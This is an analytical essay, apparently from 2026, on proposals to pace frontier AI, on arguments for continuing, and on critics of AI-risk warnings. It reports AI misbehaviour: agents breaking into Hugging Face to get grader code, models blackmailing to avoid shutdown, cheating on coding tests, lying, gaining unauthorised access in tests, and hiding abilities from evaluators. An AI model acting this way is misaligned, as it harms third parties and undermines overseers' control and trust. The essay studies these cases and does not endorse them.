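None of these documents gave a way to tell how far along a lab is. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed one on 22 November and published OpenAI's own figures as a start.

A language model works by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To test it, researchers take text that was not in its training data and look at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses of those probabilities. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, gives essentially this formula:

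$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here N is the number of tokens, and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the probabilities that the model gave to the correct ones.

Suppose the text is a line of code, *return total / count*, which is four tokens long. The model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The inverses are 2, 4, 2 and 4, which multiply to 64. The fourth root of 64 is about 2.83, which is the model's perplexity. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

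Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.04 and 0.69 for these two models. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss, which pretraining reduces.

Pachocki favors the measure because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining. Training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text, and he thinks the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness what pretraining produces. Limiting perplexity also has an advantage over limiting computing power, since labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, often far fewer. A limit on computing power set at that level would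 not have covered those models.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These figures must be log-perplexities, because perplexity can't go below 1. If they are natural logarithms, the models have gone from choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 2.2. Stanciuc notes that over this seemingly small drop, the models acquired fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity skills, and most recently the ability to get results on open problems in mathematics.

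The timing accounted for almost all of the surprise. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data, all measured on the same set of code from the company's codebase. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining could still improve.

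The bend in the curve calls for some caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord, who has written about existential risk, suspects the bend is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the scores may not be adjusted for. That change came in 2024, though, so it can't by itself explain an acceleration in 2026.

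A flat stretch earlier in the curve is a bigger problem for the proposal. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but score about the same. Anyone who used both would find it hard to believe that AI made no progress in between.

### How a shared limit would work, and what it would miss

Pachocki proposes that labs agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One candidate is a successor to today's methods of reading a model's chain of thought. After reaching the milestone, the labs could move on to the next limit. They would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims.

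He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc points out, perhaps partly because nobody knows how to choose it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A lab can forecast that its next model will score 0.75, but it can't tell from that score what the model will be able to do.

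Labs would also struggle to compare their numbers. Suppose another lab's system splits the earlier line of code into two tokens instead of four, and its model gives the whole line the same probability, 1/64. It predicts the line equally well, but its perplexity is 8, because it takes the square root of 64 instead of the fourth root. Counting per character instead of per token would fix this, but the choice of text matters too. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) built a test covering 546 kinds of English text and code because a good score on one kind does not guarantee a good score on another. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which no other lab can use. A shared test set could leak into a lab's training data, which would make the scores worthless.

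Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thanked Pachocki, published Anthropic's own loss curve and gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic calculated its loss with its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the levels.

Kaplan's most damaging point is that loss is measured only through the end of pretraining, so it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve problems and write working programs. The table shows the loss figures oaoage lists for four OpenAI models alongside Anthropic's scores for the same models on its internal measure of overall capability.

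| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the labs had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.88, GPT-4.5 would have broken the agreement and o3 would not have, although o3 is the more capable model by 12 points. GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses, although they are 22 points apart in capability. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

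The measure is also easy to cheat. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises Kaplan's argument that a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside. A limit on pretraining alone would also push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes another of Anthropic's worries, that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train, and progress would then jump as soon as the limit rose.

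These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki had written "and other measurements" from the start. Kaplan wants to add measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It is harder for a lab to fake low scores on all of these than to fake its loss. These measures are harder to define, though, and a model that recognises a test might hide some of its abilities.

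Perplexity may also capture something that capability scores miss. Models with lower perplexity tend to be able to do more without writing out their reasoning, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026). If so, a limit on perplexity would directly slow the loss of developers' main method for checking on their models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had no product to protect, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. Perplexity seems to belong in an agreement among labs, though it can't be the sole basis for one.

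### The essays of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the general idea on the company's behalf in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they keep building AI so that people stay in control, and that they want to limit how far superintelligence can pull ahead of people for the same reason. They proposed that the limits should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman explained on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and people's own capabilities grew, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

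In a short comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is logically wrong, because a limit that rises only after a lab has proved something is still a limit. But somebody has to be able to refuse to raise it. Altman and Brockman's two principles set no threshold for what a lab must prove and name nobody to judge whether it has done so. Until both exist, a lab that believes in evolving limits can do anything that a lab with no limits can do.

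*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day as the first essay, outlined legislation with five elements. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits on full recursive self-improvement. Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

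Anthropic immediately adopted one speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait would matter most in the scenario that worries Amodei, where each model builds the next one very quickly, because it would limit the company to about 26 generations a year even if building them took no time. It makes little difference now, when new models are months apart, and Anthropic has no legal obligation to keep waiting if a rival doesn't.

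The US government is the natural enforcer, but it has mixed motives. In September it obtained a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the labs promised to establish safety standards. But Axios reported that about 40% of the stock market and a record third of Americans' wealth are tied to expectations about AI, so an official who ordered a slowdown would reduce many voters' savings. A mandatory slowdown is still possible, but this suggests that governments will find it easier to require evaluators than to stop a training run.

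### The labs kept training

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, but both companies went on making their models more capable. Anthropic's loss curve ends with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, as 机器之心 noticed. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI's curve also ends with an unreleased model from November.

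This isn't simply hypocrisy, because the signers had asked for tools, not a pause, and argued that nobody could slow down safely until everyone could. But their sincerity is difficult to test, since a lab that wants a joint slowdown and a lab that only wants to be seen asking for one will both keep training until the tools exist. Whether a company gives anything up to bring the agreement closer is a better test than whether it keeps training. OpenAI let competitors see how fast its pretraining was improving, which Pachocki said took some consideration, and Anthropic let outside evaluators in. Those are real sacrifices, but small compared with training nothing new.

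The labs' own behaviour also weakens the claim that no lab can slow down alone. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Neither company waited for a treaty, and Altman has even said, as Stanciuc reported, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, a position that is hard to reconcile with the prisoner's dilemma. So far, though, the labs have shown only that they can delay by weeks, and Amodei thinks the work needs a year or two.

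## The view that careful developers should keep building

Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep training models. The blogger paddo concluded that their disagreement was "never about the facts", which is nearly right. Many people who stay at frontier labs accept that AI could slip out of human control and still think their own lab should continue. Some believe a careful developer does more good at the frontier than outside it. Others believe people will need strong, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, or that alignment improves as models improve. Someone can accept any one of these reasons and reject the others.

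### A careful lab at the frontier

The case for continuing rests on the premise that powerful AI will arrive whether or not any particular lab builds it. If a careful lab drops out, its customers and many of its researchers go to its rivals, and a less careful developer then has the world's most capable model. A lab that stays can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models before anyone else has them, and can show its competitors that a safeguard is affordable.

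OpenAI reasoned this way early. Pachocki recalls that around 2017, after more computing power had improved one project after another, the company sought far more of it than it had planned. It believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". But the money for computing power comes from investors and customers, who pay for better models, so a lab that seeks influence this way takes on the same commercial pressure it fears in its rivals. For example, investors pushed OpenAI to drop its cap on their returns.

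Whether a careful lab should stay in the race depends on quantities that nobody can measure. In a hypothetical case, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab leads and 10% if a careful one does. If staying in the race raises the careful lab's chance of leading by 30 percentage points, it lowers the overall risk by three points (30% of the ten-point difference). But another strong competitor also makes every lab hurry, and if that adds more than three points of risk, the careful lab should stay out.

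Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, called an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment, according to Fortune (2025). PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported a similar complaint from Coxon, that the companies are more focused on beating each other.

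Every competitor can also make this argument. OpenAI's founders thought that AGI needed a developer without a duty to shareholders, and Anthropic's founders thought that it needed a developer more careful than OpenAI. The two companies can't both be the most careful. Any company that trusts itself can use this reasoning to justify continuing, so using it is not evidence that the company deserves that trust. The argument would be more convincing if a lab said in advance what would make it give up its place. Pachocki comes close when he writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he leaves that decision to OpenAI.

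Samuel Marks has a more modest reason for staying. In a thread archived by The Code, he wrote that many staff desperately want to slow down, and that he works on safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction-level outcomes less likely. This reason only requires him to believe that his own work helps, which he could believe while thinking that the company should stop. It does not justify the work of colleagues who make the models more capable.

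### AI as a defence against other AI

Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defensive systems. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, so he expects agents to reach all but the most secure infrastructure and to affect much of the world without a body. Somebody may deliberately train an agent to do harm, and it would probably go beyond what its operator intended. Some agents will pursue their own objectives and get people to help by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them. He concludes that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections.

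Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this view circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The view isn't circular if the dangerous AI comes from other developers. A country that arms because its neighbours are arming is likewise making no logical mistake, but it may well be taking part in an arms race.

In 2026, though, some of the danger came from developers that aimed to defend against it. According to Fortune (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and Hugging Face detected and contained them days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its internal testing. Weeks later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Kahn notes that it was the first model OpenAI had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. A model that can find weaknesses in a power grid's software can defend the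 grid or attack it, and until developers can verify the model's alignment, they are trusting it not to attack.

Pachocki's case for using AI in defence is also stronger than his case for training more of it. He writes of a "narrow window to use the best available models" to secure critical systems, and those models already exist. Defenders need smarter ones once attackers are about to get something that today's models can't stop. If the leading labs' progress determines how fast everyone else advances, a joint slowdown would delay the attackers' models too. Defence will also be harder in some fields than in others. A company can send out a software patch in a day, but a vaccine against an engineered pathogen, a threat Pachocki mentions, would take much longer to reach everyone.

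But Pachocki also says that the need for defence must not "become an excuse for recklessness", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns become commonplace. Kahn finds this somewhat contradictory, but Pachocki does say that scaling should give way, since it "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". On that reading, he is arguing that labs may continue only while they have enough confidence in safety, and he thinks they won't meet that condition for much longer at full speed.

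### Whether alignment improves as models improve

For most of the 2010s, many researchers expected to have to get alignment right on the first attempt. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains what changed. The leading systems used to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone could teach human values to a system like that. Language models learn from human writing first, so they already have some grasp of what people mean by "helpful" or "harmless" when alignment training begins. Labs also build many versions of a model, so researchers can find a fault in one and correct it in the next.

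Adrià Garriga-Alonso found this so reassuring that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025, seeing no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", because new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have never jumped far enough ahead to seize a decisive advantage. The next month David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Neither man was on a frontier lab's staff. Both reached these views before the summer of 2026, when, by Amodei's account, progress sped up drastically. Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on progress staying smooth, so it is weaker now than when he made it.

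The fullest optimistic statement from inside a lab came from Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had lost out to products. By January 2026 he was at Anthropic, and he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the alignment problem "increasingly looks solvable" (Leike, 2026). A year earlier he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo about his fears. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He now says the memo "didn't age well".

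Automated audits changed Leike's mind. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms someone. The agent tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, and another model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models from May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Failures such as blackmail fell to "essentially 0" after simple fixes, which consisted of some example data, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for training the reward. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available, and he thinks models' awareness of being tested explains only a small part of the gain.

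Even a colleague as worried as Evan Hubinger accepts much of this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for Anthropic staff, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He also thought it would be a close call whether to prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want after learning and reflecting more, or what a median human would want after the same process. Pachocki describes Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

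Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had long been less worried than Hubinger. According to *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, he said well before the warnings of 2026 that putting the odds of AGI killing everyone at 5–10% or more was not clear thinking. Someone could share this judgement about the size of the risk without believing that alignment improves as models do.

### What good test results leave open

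Low rates of misbehaviour in tests may not carry over to real use, where people put a model in situations that no tester thought of. Later models also may not do as well as one that scored well. GPT-5.2 did well in the audits that Leike cites, but by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Even a low rate can also be too high. If a model breaks out in 1% of the situations that could prompt it to, and each situation is independent of the others, it has about a 50% chance of breaking out at least once in 69 of them. A widely used agent could encounter that many very quickly. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a professor of AI who thinks that safe AI is possible, said in December 2025 that companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

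The trend may also end when AI systems become more powerful than humans. In the same article, Amodei expects trouble to be especially likely at that transition, because the systems can then do far more, including concealing what they do. Leike's audits covered only models that had not yet reached that point.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

Leike doesn't claim that today's methods will work on superintelligence. He writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model would mean raising its score on a test that they could neither inspect nor fully trust. He argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. The model can then work out how to align its successors, and experts could check its work because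 alignment research is their own field.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith says that using AIs for this research is attractive because making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Marks described the same idea with less enthusiasm, writing that "insofar as there is a plan", it is for AIs to "align their successors better than we can align current AIs".

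Some of this has begun. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the code for Leike's research and reading most of the test transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Kahn reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

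An August 2026 study from Anthropic is the best evidence that agents can do alignment research themselves. The researchers picked ten known alignment failures, including deception, and had Claude agents look for ways to reduce them in small models. The agents proposed methods, tested them on a benchmark and tried again. They reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

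Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. Anthropic notes on its research blog that starting the agents off with human ideas did not help them. The result shows that agents can search for fixes quickly and well when they have a score to improve. It doesn't show that experts would lose if they had a month, because eight hours is very little time for research.

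That condition is the main limit on the result. Anthropic restricts its conclusion to "well-characterized failures", the easier cases in which somebody has already noticed the problem and built a test for it. Leike admits that his team spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where nobody can reliably grade the answer, and made little progress. He hopes to get around this by having models try many ideas, keep the interesting results and replicate those several times.

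Replication may help less than it seems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince developers that a badly misaligned AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. The agents share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses a certain flaw 20% of the time, five independent reviewers would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but five copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it 20% of the time. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation. A commenter on Leike's post made much the same objection, that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes.

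The agents that speed up alignment research also speed up the rest of AI research. OpenAI concedes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and Leike worries that faster progress may leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He also thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, good news about alignment is as much a reason to slow down as to continue, because each extra month of work would achieve more than if the problem were hopeless.

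## The view that the warnings are exaggerated or serve the companies

Most of the lab staff quoted so far take the danger seriously, even when they disagree about what to do. Many critics outside the labs do not take it seriously, or think that talking about it mainly helps the companies. Coxon anticipated this criticism when he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Axios summarised the usual accusation as being that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would benefit them as the dominant firms.

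Critics make four separate claims: that AI systems are not on course to escape human control, that talk of danger advertises the product's power, that it invites rules that protect the largest firms, and that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. None of these claims implies the others, since a sincere researcher can be wrong about the danger and a company can profit from a true warning.

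### Whether the systems are on course to escape

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the fear rests on a confusion about goals. In the usual story, a model picks up an unintended goal during training, works out that it should hide the goal and gather resources, and eventually turns on people. Seymour replies that a language model is a fixed function that somebody runs again and again, with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may describe a model as wanting something because the description predicts its behaviour well in the situations they have tested. But in his view a description can't cause anything, so it can't generate new goals such as self-preservation.

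A chess program doesn't want anything in Seymour's sense either, but it will sacrifice its queen to win. Control depends on whether a system finds and takes intermediate steps that nobody asked for, and some systems already do. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade them, according to NPR. They apparently broke into another company for that purpose, although the investigators found the agents' motives varied and sometimes unclear. The attack is much weaker evidence that a model would hide its goal until it could seize power.

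Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI companies, objects more narrowly to the claim that AI will kill everyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he says he doesn't believe machines are trying to take over the world, now or any time soon, though he expects superintelligence eventually. Even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, he writes, somebody would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every last person. He says he has never seen anyone do this with nuance, and he finds the attempt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, weak and unconvincing.

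One reply is that you can expect to lose to a much better chess player without knowing which move will beat you. But people know this about chess from millions of games, and there is no record of contests with a superintelligence. Marcus's objection is a good argument against confident predictions of extinction. It is weaker against the fear that AI could permanently take power from people, because that could happen without everyone dying.

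Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, treats the Hugging Face attack as a good example of what to expect if the labs carry on as they are: "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The same attack made Amodei worry about agents taking over the whole internet within a year. They disagree largely because they have different expectations of how capable agents will become, and some sceptics have a poor record on that question. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, recalls that Marcus wrote in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, that deep learning (the method behind modern AI) was hitting a wall. Similar headlines returned in late 2024. Lovely concedes that AI may not keep improving, but nobody knows when it will stop.

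The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology. They think it will change the world over decades, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly no matter how quickly the tools improve. They think this leaves time for ordinary safeguards, such as audits and limits on what a system may access. This seems right about hospitals and tax offices, but less so about the AI labs, which adopt their own models almost at once. At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code.

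People who doubt the catastrophe need not oppose work on safety. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more soothing about the danger in September. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, paraphrases Huang's message as "everything is going to be fine" and considers it no more credible than Altman's assurances. Nvidia sells chips to the labs and would presumably lose orders in a slowdown, so the objection that the labs have money at stake in their warnings also applies to Huang's reassurance.

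### Whether danger sells

Seymour argues in Jacobin that saying AI might kill everyone helps advertise it, because a machine powerful enough to destroy us also sounds like a machine worth a massive share of society's resources. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise blames the industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else. Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has made the frontier labs richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time somebody says that AI will kill us all.

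Neither Seymour nor Marcus thinks Coxon was lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career. Both describe an effect of the warnings, which doesn't depend on anybody's motive. Newport suspects that OpenAI's interest in selling shares may have added to the pressure behind the Hugging Face attack, but conversations with people connected to the labs have convinced him that belief in futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour.

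The cruder theory, that companies issue warnings to sell shares, is easier to test. If it is right, the people who warn should stand to gain from doing so, the warnings should intensify as a share sale approaches, and companies should emphasize them to investors.

Coxon doesn't fit the theory that the warnings serve the companies, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less by speaking out, and Seymour describes Hubinger's post as officially approved. But Hubinger admitted in the post that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Approving that admission less than seven weeks before publishing its prospectus would have been unlikely to raise the company's share price.

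Anthropic was preparing a share sale from June 2026 onwards, so almost any warning it gave in those months would have come shortly before the sale and could look suspicious. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and three days later it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Amodei's warning about the internet came on 12 September and the public prospectus on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, gives 19 November as the day the company was due to go public. Altman and Amodei had already signed the one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023.

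A comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic counts against the theory that the warnings are a way to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described the two companies when Anthropic's prospectus seemed perhaps a week away and OpenAI's was further off. Anthropic was appealing to customers, promising that its updated models would step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, and its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, predicted that future agents would seek to become "sovereign" from human control. If the theory were right, the company closer to its sale should have sounded more alarmed. This is only one comparison, though, and Amodei published his own alarming essay in the run-up to Anthropic's offering.

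It also isn't clear that investors pay more for shares in a company because its technology might be dangerous. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said this could lead some investors to discount the stock.

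Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised a total of $141 billion. Seymour and Marcus can cite that figure, but the company also had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which gave investors a more ordinary reason to buy shares. Nobody knows how much they would have invested if Anthropic's leaders had never mentioned extinction.

### What Anthropic told investors

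If the warnings were advertising, we would expect Anthropic to emphasize the danger in its prospectus, where a company speaks to investors most directly. But Mowshowitz read the document closely and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as a prosaic problem, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

The risk section is still blunt in places. Anthropic wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as quoted by Nolan. It also wrote that misaligned behaviour by the models it uses internally could leave them "operating outside of our intended controls". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, a warning that does little to promote the company.

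But these sentences don't show that Anthropic thinks such outcomes are likely. Lawyers routinely list remote risks, usually without estimating their probability, because investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk that later loses them money, and warning about a disaster that never happens does the company almost no harm.

The length of the section is even weaker evidence. According to Mills, the quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words about its own risks, not so far short of Anthropic's 69,800. Anthropic's section stands out for its content, as Mills considers the company the first in modern history to go to such existential extremes.

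Companies' statements about past events deserve more weight than their statements about what could happen, because a company that misdescribes an event has told investors something false. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

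The State of AI observed that for five years existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its competitors. The law punishes a company much more for understating a risk in a prospectus, which its directors have to sign, than for overstating it. That weakens the argument a sceptic might make, that the quieter tone of Anthropic's prospectus shows what the company believes when exaggeration has consequences. If Anthropic did tone the danger down, it probably wanted to look like a sound investment, which suggests its leaders didn't expect danger to attract buyers.

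Seymour's best evidence comes from outside the filing's risk section. Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, and the company claims that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Investors therefore hear the same development described as both a source of profit and a danger. For them, any honest warning about how fast the models improve is also evidence that the plan is working.

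### Rules that protect the largest firms

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it can happen even when the rules look fair. If audits and resident evaluators cost every AI developer $50 million a year, Anthropic could cover that with about seven hours of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, while a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would have to spend all of it.

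Whether this happens depends on which companies the rules cover. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants them to apply only to the few frontier labs, which would exempt the start-up until it caught up. A joint slowdown is more open to Sacks's charge, because it could keep the current leaders ahead.

Controls the US government imposed earlier in 2026 hurt the largest labs. The White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and a similar directive made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called this "hugely bearish" for investors. Chinese open models were gaining users in the same weeks, though Axios attributed this to their low cost.

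Sacks opposed these restrictions too, arguing that America wins the AI race by being pro-innovation. He has therefore complained both that regulation shelters the leading American labs and that it holds them back. Different rules could do either, so he isn't necessarily contradicting himself, but which complaint applies depends on the rule. A rule that suits Anthropic may still be needed, though the company's interest in the outcome is a reason for someone else to write the details.

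### Attention to present harms

Seymour regards extinction as a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists some of that damage: fake pornography of people who never consented to it, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, the theft of artists' and writers' work, and a wave of hacks that some called Black October. He acknowledges that the effects on jobs have been smaller than some expected.

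It is hard to show that one worry crowds out another, partly because they overlap. The Hugging Face attack harmed a company and also alarmed people who fear an AI takeover. Better security for agents would help with both problems. But an agreement to limit how fast models improve does nothing for someone whose face appears in fake pornography, and because legislators have limited time, those two problems do compete for their attention.

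Newport also argues that the pursuit of superintelligence directly causes harm now. He calls OpenAI's behaviour before the attack negligent and thinks its staff probably justified it because it served the grander goal of "summoning a digital God". If he is right, their belief in superintelligence did harm by making them careless.

Marcus shares several of these criticisms but not Sacks's conclusion. According to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026), Marcus expects AI to cost human lives and thinks neither self-regulation by the companies nor the White House's safety frameworks will be enough. He rejects Coxon's forecast of extinction but wants governments to restrain the companies.

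## How many insiders are worried, and how worried they are

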